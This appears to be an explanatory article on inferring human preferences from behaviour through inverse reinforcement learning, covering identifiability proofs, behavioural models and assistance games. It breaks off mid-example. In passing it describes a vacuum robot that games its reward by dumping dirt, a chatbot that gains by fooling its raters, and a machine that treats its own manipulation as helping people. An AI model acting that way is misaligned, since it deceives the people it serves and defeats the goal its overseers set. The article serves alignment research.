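# Learning human preferences from observed behaviour: the technical challenges

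## How a machine infers what someone wants from what they do

Preference inference means working out what a person wants from what they do. Waiters do it when they bring a regular customer black coffee without being asked. Economists use formal versions to predict how people will respond to a new tax or price, and psychologists use them to model how one person infers another's goal. Since 2000, computer scientists have tried to give machines the same ability, for uses such as merging into traffic, flying helicopters and answering questions in a chatbot.

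A machine that infers what a person wants, called the learner, can't observe the person's preferences directly, so it works from a record of their choices. It searches for a reward function that would explain those choices. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation and action a number for how much the person wants it. The learner faces four technical problems. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour. People make mistakes, and their mistakes are not all random. Different people want different things, so a machine that serves many people has to combine conflicting wishes. The amount of computation also grows quickly with the size of the environment.

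### Why infer a reward function

A designer could instead write the reward function by hand. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives chess as an easy case, with a reward of 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Housework is harder, as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows with a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot does best by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) tries to write a rule for merging onto a busy motorway. If the rule gives +1 whenever the difference in speed between two cars shrinks and −1 whenever it grows, the cars will match speeds, but the rule doesn't make them keep a safe distance from the cars in front and behind.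 The designer then adds more terms and has to balance them against each other. Driving also motivated *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004), since it is hard to state exactly how a good driver trades one aim off against another.

Another option, called imitation learning, is to copy the behaviour without inferring preferences, by training a model to predict which action the person takes in each situation. It doesn't assume that the person's actions serve any purpose, and it often works well enough where the future resembles the recorded data. But a copied habit of taking the second exit is useless once roadworks close that exit, whereas the goal "get to work quickly and avoid tolls" can still be used to choose a route. Arora and Doshi credit Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, with the argument that even a slight change in how the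 environment responds to actions can make copied behaviour unsuitable, while the reward function still applies, perhaps with values added for a few new situations.

Economists give the same reason. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied so little that past data are almost no help in predicting what Danes would do under a low one. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then computed what the same people would do under other rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol raised total revenue from cars, cut carbon dioxide emissions and left most citizens better off.

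All of this depends on the learner having found the right reward function, or one close enough. A wrong one can reproduce the recorded behaviour perfectly and still lead to the wrong actions in a new environment, in which case it has no advantage over copying the behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore distinguish inferring rewards only to build a better imitator, where it doesn't matter whether they are the person's real ones, from inferring them to learn the person's preferences, where it matters a great deal.

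### A kitchen as a decision process

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, which models a task in five parts. An example is someone's kitchen in the morning, where there is always tea but the coffee sometimes runs out.

- The states are the situations that can arise. Here they are the number of cups left in the bag of coffee: two, one or none.
- The actions are what the person can do: brew tea, brew coffee if there is any, or walk to the shop.
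- The transition probabilities link each state and action to the next state. A cup of coffee leaves one fewer in the bag, and a walk to the shop nearly always ends with a full one. "Markov" means that only the present state and action matter, and not how the kitchen got that way.
- The reward function gives each state and action its number.
- The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 for how much a reward one step later counts compared with the same reward now.

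A policy gives the probability that the person will take each action in each state, such as "brew coffee nine times out of ten when there is some, and go to the shop when there is none".

A sensible person judges an action by its value, which is its immediate reward plus the discounted rewards that can follow. Suppose the coffee bag is empty. A coffee has a reward of 1, a tea 0, and a walk to the shop, which uses up the morning, −0.5. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a trip that always succeeds, the walk followed by two mornings of coffee is worth −0.5 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.21. Three mornings of tea are worth 0, so the person goes. With a discount factor of 0.3, the walk and the coffee are worth −0.5 + 0.3 + 0.09 = −0.11, so the person stays in and drinks tea. An observer who sees tea every morning might conclude that this person prefers tea, when the person prefers coffee but is impatient.

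### Running the calculation backwards

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a good policy by trial and error. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the inverse problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They described the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, and offered three algorithms: two for a learner that knows the entire policy, and one for the more realistic case of a learner that has only a finite number of runs, or trajectories. The set is large, and even includes the function that gives every action a reward of zero, under which any behaviour is optimal. To choose among these functions, Ng and Russell used the heuristic of preferring the one that most sharply separates the observed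 policy from the alternatives.

Economists reached a similar method earlier. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's work on one-off choices to choices over time. The resulting field, dynamic discrete choice, also fits a reward function (economists usually call it "utility") to recorded decisions inside a Markov decision process. The two fields developed separately. According to Rawat and Rust, economists mainly want to predict what people would do, and how well off they would be, under a law or tax that nobody has tried, while machine learning researchers mainly want to train a machine to do the task.

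### Three models of the person

In both fields, inferring rewards from behaviour requires an assumption about how a reward function produces behaviour, called the behavioural model. According to Skalse and Abate, most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms use one of three such models.

In the optimal model, which Ng and Russell used, the person always takes an action with the highest value and so never makes a mistake.

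Boltzmann rationality does leave room. The person takes better actions more often, by a margin that depends on how much better they are:

P(a | s) = exp(beta × Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(beta × Q(s, b))

The left side is the probability that the person takes action a in state s. Q(s, a) is the value of that action if the person acts optimally from then on, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum runs over every action b open to the person, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Beta is the rationality parameter. At 0 all actions are equally likely, and as beta grows the person's behaviour gets closer to the optimal model. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the formula by assuming the learner knows only how far the person's choices fall short of the best on average, with a larger shortfall giving a smaller beta. Of all the choice patterns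 with that average shortfall, the Boltzmann one has the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond what the learner knows.

Maximum causal entropy uses the same formula with a different measure of an action's value. It assumes the person maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random, weighted by alpha, and 1/alpha takes the place of beta. A Boltzmann-rational person may make a mistake now but values the future as though no more mistakes will follow. Under maximum causal entropy, the value of an action already allows for later randomness, so the person tends to avoid plans that one mistake would ruin. Skalse and Abate give the example of choosing between a direct train and a route with several changes that is slightly faster if every connection works out. An optimal traveller may well change trains, but one who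 allows for mistakes is more likely to take the direct train.

Maximum causal entropy also connects the two fields. In dynamic discrete choice, the person makes no mistakes. Each option carries a small extra reward that only the person can observe, and the person picks the best option with the extras included. Tea, for example, may be more welcome on a morning when the person has a sore throat. If the extras follow a particular skewed bell curve, the Gumbel distribution, and are independent from one morning to the next, the choice probabilities are exactly those of maximum causal entropy, as Rawat and Rust show. The formula therefore fits equally well whether a tea drinker who has coffee one morning slipped or had a reason. The difference doesn't affect predictions of the next cup, but it matters for a machine that is supposed to help, because the coffee could be a mistake worth preventing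 or what the person wanted.

Researchers do not think any of the three models describes people accurately. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and behavioural psychology. In practice there is always some misspecification, a mismatch between the learner's behavioural model and how the person behaves.

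### Tea or coffee

A small example shows how the behavioural model affects an inference. A person chooses between tea and coffee each morning. Both are always in the cupboard, so each choice affects only that day's drink. The learner considers two hypotheses, that the person prefers tea and that the person prefers coffee, and in each the preferred drink is worth 1 more than the other. It initially gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5, then observes the person choose tea three times and coffee once.

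Using Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the recorded choices if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. With beta at 2, someone who prefers tea picks it with probability e²/(e² + 1), about 0.88, and picks coffee with probability 0.12. The record then has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.12, about 0.08, if the person prefers tea, and 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.12 × 0.88, about 0.0015, if the person prefers coffee. The ratio is about 55 to 1, which raises the probability of "prefers tea" from 0.5 to about 0.98. With beta at 0.5, the ratio is only 2.7 to 1 and the probability rises to about 0.73.

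| Beta | Chance that someone who prefers tea picks tea | Probability of "prefers tea" after three teas and one coffee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.98 |

Every row uses the same cups and differs only in the assumed rationality, beta, which determines how quickly the learner becomes sure. At beta 2, the learner reaches a probability of 0.98 after seeing two more teas than coffees, but at beta 0.5 it would need to see eight more.

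Only the surplus of teas over coffees affects the result, because each tea multiplies the odds on "prefers tea" by exp(beta × 1) and each coffee divides them by the same amount. With beta fixed at 2, a record of 101 teas and 99 coffees therefore also gives 0.98. Anyone would guess from that record that the person hardly cares, or that beta is far below 2, but the learner's hypotheses include neither possibility. A learner can treat beta as unknown too, though this requires a larger calculation. The optimal model fails even on the original four cups, because the one coffee rules out a preference for tea and the three teas rule out a preference for coffee, leaving no hypothesis.

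### Ratings are choices too

Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human signal, not only what people do of their own accord, as a choice from a set of options, and apply the Boltzmann formula to each. A demonstration is a choice among all the ways the person could have done the task. Someone who switches a robot off has chosen that over letting it carry on, so the robot should infer that the person preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. A row of shoes by the front door is also evidence, because somebody went to the trouble of lining them up. The learner has to know what the options were, however. Someone who makes tea three times in a row has not shown a preference for tea over coffee if there was no coffee in the cupboard. Jeon and colleagues warn that a learner can get the set of options wrong when it cannot see them.

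Chatbot developers rely heavily on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a person sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. The developers fit a reward function to many such picks and then train the chatbot to score well on it. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the question is who the president of South Africa is. One model answers Jacob Zuma. Another names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking the latest sources, and the person picks that answer. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

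The usual formula for these picks is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It sets the probability of preferring answer A to answer B at exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the reward of an answer. This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and beta equal to 1, and with tea and coffee as the options it gives the third row of the table. The economists' reading also applies, since the formula corresponds to Gumbel-distributed noise, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes. Comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, because adding the same number to every reward changes no probability.

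### Assistance games

In the cases so far, the person acts and the learner records. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in building a helpful robot this way. First, a robot that adopts the person's reward function as its own will want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, a person who just makes coffee as usual teaches the robot poorly. The robot would learn more if the person showed it where the spare supplies are and explained what to do about a pot left on the heat, and if it asked questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol is for.

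Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed an alternative, the assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. It is a Markov decision process with two players, a person and a machine, each with their own actions. At the start, a reward function is drawn at random from a range of possibilities. The person learns which one was drawn, while the machine knows only how likely each was. On every turn, both players act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's reward function. A solution is a pair of policies that maximizes the expected total discounted reward. Teaching and asking are not built into the rules, but both can increase the reward, because the machine can serve the person better once it has found out what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting as an expert would when working alone is not, in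 general, the person's best policy in such a game.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) contrasts assistance games with training on human ratings. A chatbot rewarded for a rater's approval can gain by fooling the rater. In an assistance game, the reward depends on what the person really wants, so approval won by deception brings no reward. Solving the game still requires a model of human behaviour, and Laidlaw and colleagues point out that this model must also predict how people respond to the machine's actions.

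Russell has built a general proposal on the same idea. In what Russell calls the standard model of AI, people fix an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell would replace this with three principles. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible; it is initially uncertain about what those preferences are; and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. Russell includes the uncertainty deliberately, arguing in an essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences that it makes machines more "robust, controllable, and deferential". In an October 2026 interview for The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*, Russell called machines that know exactly what people want an unattainable goal.

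### The measurement problem

Suppose a learner observes someone for a year and infers a reward function. Nobody can check it directly against the person's own reward function, which cannot be observed. Asking the person does not settle the matter, because the answer is more behaviour to interpret.

Arora and Doshi consider several ways to score a learner. Comparing its reward function directly with the true one is misleading, because doubling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged, while two functions that agree almost everywhere can lead to very different policies. Comparing policies is also misleading, because the one state in which they differ may be the one on which the task depends. Arora and Doshi settle on the inverse learning error, which is the gap between the value of the person's policy and the value of the policy the learner derives, both measured by the true reward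 function. Researchers can compute it only where they already have that function.

The evidence comes from four kinds of work, including proofs and simulations. A proof covers every reward function, but only for people who behave as it assumes. In a simulation, the researcher writes a reward function, programs an artificial person to act on it, and compares that function with the one the learner recovers. This comparison is exact, but the artificial person makes only the mistakes the researcher thought to include.

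Experimenters can also give a real person a goal. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in a version of the building game Minecraft, where participants worked towards a target house that the assistant could not see. Each block that anyone placed or broke scored +1 if it brought the building a step closer to the target and −1 if it took it a step further away. This produced human behaviour with a known goal, but the experimenters chose the house, and people who build to order may not behave like people who build what they want.

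When people pursue their own ends, researchers can check an inferred reward function only indirectly. They can test whether it predicts choices that the learner has not seen, or whether users accept the machine's suggestions and say they are satisfied. A good fit to behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, because the wrong reward function can also fit. Rawat and Rust give a recipe that, under the maximum causal entropy model, always reproduces a person's behaviour exactly. It sets the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability that the person takes it, which is not, in general, the person's actual reward function.

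## Proofs about what behaviour can reveal

Rawat and Rust's recipe shows that a wrong reward function can fit behaviour perfectly, and more data of the same kind may not help. To find out how much would remain unknown even with unlimited data, theorists assume that the learner knows the environment and the person's whole policy. They then work out which reward functions could have produced that policy. If there is only one, they call it identifiable.

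The results depend heavily on whether the learner also knows the right behavioural model for the person. Learning preferences is easier when it does.

### Perfect people reveal less than people who slip

Ng and Russell's zero reward function fits any policy because it makes every action equally good. Skalse and Abate exclude it by assuming that an optimal person takes every optimal action at least some of the time, so an action the person never takes must be worse. Many other functions still fit, because the learner can assign any value to each state, then set the rewards so that the person's actions achieve exactly that value and all other actions fall short by any positive amount. If someone drinks coffee every morning, an observer can tell that they rank coffee first, but not whether tea or hot water comes second. Skalse and Abate prove that in every environment with more than one state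 or more than two actions, some reward functions have the same optimal actions but rank the other policies differently.

Mistakes reveal some of the missing information. If a Boltzmann-rational person sometimes has tea by mistake and hardly ever has hot water, the learner can work out how far each falls below coffee. Skalse and Abate show that only two kinds of change to the reward function leave a Boltzmann-rational policy unchanged, and that the same is true of a maximum causal entropy policy, with the same two kinds. Their reward function depends on the next state as well as the present state and action, so a trip to the shop can be worth more when it ends with coffee.

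One of the two is potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. Any numbers will do. Then change the reward function R₁ into R₂:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The person loses the potential of the state they leave and gains the discounted potential of the state they enter.

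The kitchen example from the previous section shows the effect. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, every trip to the shop succeeds, and each state's potential is the number of cups left in the bag.

| Cups left | Action | Cups left next morning | Original reward | Reshaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Coffee | 1 | 1 | −0.1 |
| 2 | Tea | 2 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 2 | Shop | 2 | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| 1 | Coffee | 0 | 1 | 0 |
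| 1 | Tea | 1 | 0 | −0.1 |
| 1 | Shop | 2 | −0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0 | Tea | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Shop | 2 | −0.5 | 1.3 |

The last two columns seem to describe different people, but a walk followed by two coffees is worth the same to both. One likes coffee and puts up with the walk to get it. The other loves walking to the shop with an empty bag and gets nothing out of the coffee. The total is 1.21 for the coffee lover and 1.3 − 0.09 + 0 = 1.21 for the walker. If both are Boltzmann-rational with beta at 1, they go to the shop on 61% of the mornings when the bag is empty, and they behave alike in the other states too.

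Entering a state s′ adds γΦ(s′) to the person's reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts Φ(s′), which is discounted to γΦ(s′), so the two cancel. Along any course of action, the only term left is the one subtracted for the starting state, which is the same whatever the person does next. The differences in value between actions therefore don't change, and under the Boltzmann formula only those differences affect behaviour.

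Rawat and Rust's recipe is a case of potential shaping. Under maximum causal entropy with alpha set to 1, an action's log probability equals its true reward, shaped using the person's state values as potentials. This shaped reward already includes every consequence of the action, so a person who had it as their reward function would behave identically without looking ahead.

The other undetectable change is next-state redistribution. When an action can lead to several states, only its average reward affects behaviour, so reward can move from one outcome to another as long as the average stays the same. Outcomes that never happen can have any reward.

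### Taking the reward function somewhere else

If the machine acts in the same environment where it watched the person, neither change does any harm. Skalse and Abate prove that, for a Boltzmann-rational person, every reward function that fits the person's policy ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. For an optimal person, every reward function that fits at least has the same best policies as the true one. Both results assume that the behavioural model is exactly right, although no behavioural model is.

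This becomes a problem when circumstances change. Suppose the shop closes for a month, so a walk there ends with the bag still empty. The coffee lover stays in and drinks tea. A machine that has learned the reshaped column assigns 1.3 to the walk, so it recommends a pointless walk every morning. Its data could not have revealed this error, because the person had never walked to a closed shop.

Changing the discount factor can cause the same problem. At 0.3, the walk and two coffees are worth −0.11 under the original rewards, so tea at home is better. Under the reshaped rewards they are worth 1.3 − 0.03 + 0 = 1.27, so the machine sends the person out.

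Skalse and Abate illustrate next-state redistribution with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it goes right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability one third, and the other directions work similarly. One reward function gives 1 for any step that ends further right and −1 for any that ends further left. Another gives −1 for a step straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal step to the right, with the signs reversed for steps to the left. Both give 0 for a step straight up or down. On the slippery grid, trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, trying to go left earns −1, and trying to go up or down earns 0. If the floor dries and every move goes where the robot intends, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

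Skalse and Abate prove that even a small change in the environment can cause a large error. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies alike, to 1, the largest distance possible. If the distance is small, acting on the wrong function loses little reward. If the transition probabilities change at all, every set of reward functions that fit the same behaviour contains functions up to distance 1 apart in the new environment. The same happens if the discount factor changes, unless the person's actions make no difference to what happens. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, for example, a potential of 100 on an intermediate state shifts the value of passing through it by 0.01 × 100 = 1. A larger potential shifts it by more, and a large enough one outweighs everything else the person cares about.

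These proofs cover the worst case. A learner that happens to pick the original column of the kitchen table will do fine when the shop closes, but it can't know that it picked the right one. Outside knowledge can help. If the learner is sure that rewards depend only on the state and the action, and never on the outcome, it can rule out next-state redistribution on its own. This doesn't help in the kitchen example, because the reshaped column also gives one reward to each state and action. Skalse and Abate mention stricter assumptions that would exclude shaping too, such as a reward for only a single transition, but the assumption has to be true of the person.

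This weakens the main argument for inferring rewards instead of copying behaviour.

### Watching the person in several environments

Watching the person while the shop is closed can solve the problem that the closure caused. The learner sees someone who mostly stays in with a cup of tea, and the reshaped column no longer fits this behaviour.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a method. Their learner can set any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states and actions and watch how the person behaves under each. Their algorithm needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward function, up to adding a constant to every reward or multiplying them all by the same positive number. Behaviour cannot reveal these differences because they don't affect which behaviour is optimal. The missing scale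 doesn't matter when a machine serves one person, but it is an obstacle to adding up the preferences of several. Amin and Singh also considered the more realistic case of a learner that must choose from a fixed list of environments, and showed that picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy.

Observing people in two environments can be enough to identify their rewards almost completely. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves this for people who follow maximum causal entropy and whose rewards depend only on state and action. In one environment, the learner could calculate every reward exactly if it knew the value of each state, but those values are unknown. A second environment, with other transition probabilities or another discount factor, has its own unknown values, but the rewards behind both policies must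 be the same. When the environments differ in the right way, either the rewards are determined up to an added constant or no reward function fits both policies. If none fits, the learner knows that something in its assumptions is wrong.

Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extended such conditions to any number of observed people who share one reward function, and to learners that know the transition probabilities only approximately. They suggest that observing one person in a changing environment would work just as well, provided that the person adapts to the changes and keeps the same preferences. Their paper also contains a negative result for variables that nobody's actions can influence, such as the weather. A person who enjoys sunny days for their own sake makes the same choices as one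 who doesn't care, because neither can change the weather, so a learner can't tell them apart however many environments it observes.

Watching people takes time and money, so it matters which environments the learner picks. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) give the most recent result on this in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner has a finite list of environments and asks for a demonstration in one of them each round. At first it goes through the list in turn, because it knows too little to choose well. After that it picks the environment where it would learn most about the parts of the reward function it is still unsure of. The learned rewards are then used to derive a policy, and the error is that policy's worst shortfall in value across the listed environments. Villin and colleagues prove that this error falls roughly in inverse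 proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that does not depend on the length of the list. In an environment that is not on the list, there may be a further error that no number of demonstrations can remove, because some parts of the reward function may affect behaviour there but in none of the listed environments.

Villin and colleagues also ran simulations in which a program that followed the assumed behavioural model exactly stood in for the person. In one, the task was to reach one of three goals in a maze, and the learner could choose among 100 mazes. A version of the learner that skipped the opening phase needed 20 demonstrations to do as well as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes in which walls blocked off all the goals. In those mazes the simulated person wandered at random, so the learner could conclude that no reachable square was better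 than any other.

In another simulation, Villin and colleagues gave the learner 100 demonstrations and tested it on 1,000 environments it had never seen. When the environments on the list differed from each other in irregular ways, the version without an opening phase had a worst-case shortfall of 0.13, compared with 0.24 for a learner that inferred rewards from a single environment and 0.20 for one that copied the person's behaviour in a single environment. This is what one would expect from the proofs, since rewards inferred from one environment may be no better than imitation. The simulated tasks were small, with at most 49 states, and the guarantees hold only if the learner knows in advance which features the reward function depends on and how random the person's behaviour is.

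### A person of unknown rationality

All of these results assume that the learner knows the person's behavioural model. People have hundreds of documented biases, and nobody has a complete model of them, so the learner may have to infer both what the person wants and how well they pursue it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions.

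They describe a person as a pair made up of a reward function, with values between −1 and 1, and a planner, which maps a reward function to a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, haste, forgetfulness and bias. The learner sees the complete policy and has to split it into the two parts. A pair is compatible with the policy if the planner, applied to the reward function, gives exactly that policy.

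Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because it can be combined with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple. Suppose someone leaves home without an umbrella on rainy days and gets soaked.

- The indifferent planner returns the observed policy whatever the reward function is, and here it comes with a reward of zero for everything. On this account the person has no wishes at all, and going out without the umbrella is just what they do.
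- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It comes with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does in each state and 0 to everything else. On this account the person is perfectly rational and wanted to get soaked.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the signs are reversed, so that whatever the person does has a reward of −1 and everything else has 0. On this account the person hates everything they do and picks it without fail.

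All three match the person's behaviour exactly. A machine that used the first would have no reason to do anything for the person. One that used the second would help them leave the umbrella behind, and one that used the third would try to bring about anything other than what they normally do. More observation does not help here as it did with the shop. Each pair contains the person's policy, so the learner can extend all three to fit whatever the person does in a new situation.

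Armstrong and Mindermann measure the possible harm with regret, the value of the best policy minus the value of the machine's policy, both under the true reward function. They use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for machines with a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy the machine follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

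The reason is that changing the sign of a reward function swaps its best and worst policies. Let R be the reward function with the largest gap in value between its best and worst policies, and let D be that gap. The value of the machine's policy under R lies somewhere between the two. If it is in the lower half of that range, the regret under R is at least D/2. If it is in the upper half, the regret under −R is at least D/2. For a single choice between tea and coffee, with rewards from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. A machine that always serves tea can have a regret of 2, while one that tosses a coin has an expected regret of at most 1, and no machine can guarantee less. Observing the person does not lower this bound, because every reward function is compatible with the person's policy.

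### Why simpler explanations do not help

This kind of impossibility is common in learning theory. Infinitely many curves fit any finite set of data points, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. "Wants to stay dry and is forgetful" seems simpler than "hates everything and always picks the worst option", so a preference for simplicity might rule out the odd pairs.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does not. They measure an object's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Applying a compatible pair's planner to its reward function gives the policy and takes only a short extra instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each of the three odd pairs consists of the policy and a short extra instruction, such as "ignore the input" or "take the largest", so they are among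 the simplest compatible pairs.

Reversing the signs gives a worse result. Suppose a new planner flips the sign of any reward function and then acts as the true planner would. Paired with the negative of the true reward function, it produces the same behaviour as the true pair, because the two minus signs cancel. The new pair is about as simple as the true one, but it implies that the person wants the exact opposite of what they do want.

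The remaining step is a conjecture that the true pair is much more complex than the simplest ones. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by pointing out how much detail a realistic account of someone's biases must contain. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. An account of this bias would have to include how strong it is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and within them, and change their minds when someone argues with them. So a split into wants and errors contains information that the behaviour lacks. They add that philosophers have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without agreeing on one.

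### How well the argument holds up

The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. In a language where the single character "0" stands for the true pair and every other pair takes millions of characters, a preference for simplicity would give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann admit this and limit their theorems to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as putting a minus sign on both parts of a pair or building the greedy pair from a policy, add at most c to the length of a program. The programs for the odd pairs are then within c of the shortest possible length. How small c has to be is a matter of judgement. In ordinary languages the operations are short (picking the largest value takes a simple loop), and to design a language that favours the true pair, someone would already have to know what the person wanted.

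Two explanations of comparable complexity can still differ greatly in probability. Under the usual simplicity rule, each additional bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a ten-bit difference amounts to odds of about 1,000 to 1. The theorem limits the gap in length between the true pair and its mirror image to a constant, but it doesn't establish which is shorter. A preference for simplicity might therefore favour one of them quite strongly, but for reasons that have more to do with the programming language than with the person.

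The conjecture is easier to challenge. Perhaps the shortest way to describe someone's behaviour is to describe what they want and how they go about getting it. The true pair would then be about as short as the odd ones, which have to encode the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann do not rule this out. It would be most likely if the brain stored a reward function and ran a planner on it, but there is little reason to think that it does. Even if it did, the mirror image would differ in length by only a few bits.

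Other repairs do not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length, which might penalise the greedy pair for consulting the person's whole policy once for every possible action, does not remove the indifferent pair. It does not remove the other two either if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Limiting only the reward's complexity still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring both parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use one of them in some states and another in the rest.

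People can tell each other's wishes from their mistakes, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. Boltzmann rationality is one example. It assumes that the actions a person takes more often are better for them, which rules out the anti-greedy account. But it is wrong about many people, so Armstrong and Mindermann hope for weaker assumptions that would still allow the rest to be learned from data.

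One of their suggestions is to look at how a person reaches a decision as well as at the decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, have judged from his manner that he has the tens, and want to flatter him by losing. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, but both lead her to call. If she were a computer program, we could read the code to check whether it estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad. That works only if the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents that chance, and a brain has no labels. Armstrong and Mindermann note that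 with a human Alice we would watch what she does when she knows Bob's hand, but that interpreting people this way already relies on many normative assumptions.

The choice of assumption also matters when the machine can change how the person behaves. Suppose it shows someone a manipulative advert and they buy the product. The purchase could mean that they are rational and want the product, or that the advert overrode their wants without changing them. A machine that assumes buyers are rational will treat its manipulation as having helped the person.

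### Predicting people is a different task

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, makes a related argument without theorems in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, on the wiki Arbital. He imagines a learner with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. This is the "easy" problem because it removes every difficulty of collecting data and computing, but Christiano considers it wide open.

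Christiano's problem starts with perfect predictions of a person's behaviour, so the usual way of improving a machine learning model, making its predictions more accurate, cannot help. Perfect predictions alone only allow a machine to act as the person would. To do better, it needs a model of which parts of the behaviour to keep and which to discard as errors. This model of the errors determines everything the machine will do differently from the person, and Christiano calls it "the main affair". Accuracy cannot guide the choice of this model, because the greedy pair and the true pair predict the same behaviour, even though the greedy pair contains no errors.

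Christiano doubts that anyone can write such a model by hand, and thinks doing so would probably be no easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour. Looking for the brain's real objective may not work either. If there is a principled answer to what evolution built the brain to maximise, Christiano's best guess is reproductive success, which is not what people want when they ask a machine for help.

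Christiano argues from plausibility, and accepts that the method could succeed on narrow tasks. When people drive from one place to another, for example, they come close to rational behaviour and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano expects the method to fail on broader tasks, such as designing a city or running a company, where people's decisions have consequences far beyond the task.

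## Proofs about wrong models of the person

Christiano argues that everything depends on the model of a person's errors. If so, it matters how wrong that model can be before the learner gets the preferences wrong too. Suppose someone prefers the café at the far end of the street but, out of habit, goes to the near one 7 mornings in 10. The learner's model leaves out the habit and treats the person as Boltzmann-rational with beta at 2. The learner starts with two equally likely hypotheses: the person values the near café 1 more than the far one, or the reverse.

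After ten mornings the learner has observed seven visits to the near café and three to the far one. As in the tea and coffee example, only the difference between the two counts matters. A difference of four puts the odds on "prefers the near café" at e⁸, about 3,000 to 1, so the learner assigns 99.97% probability to the wrong answer.

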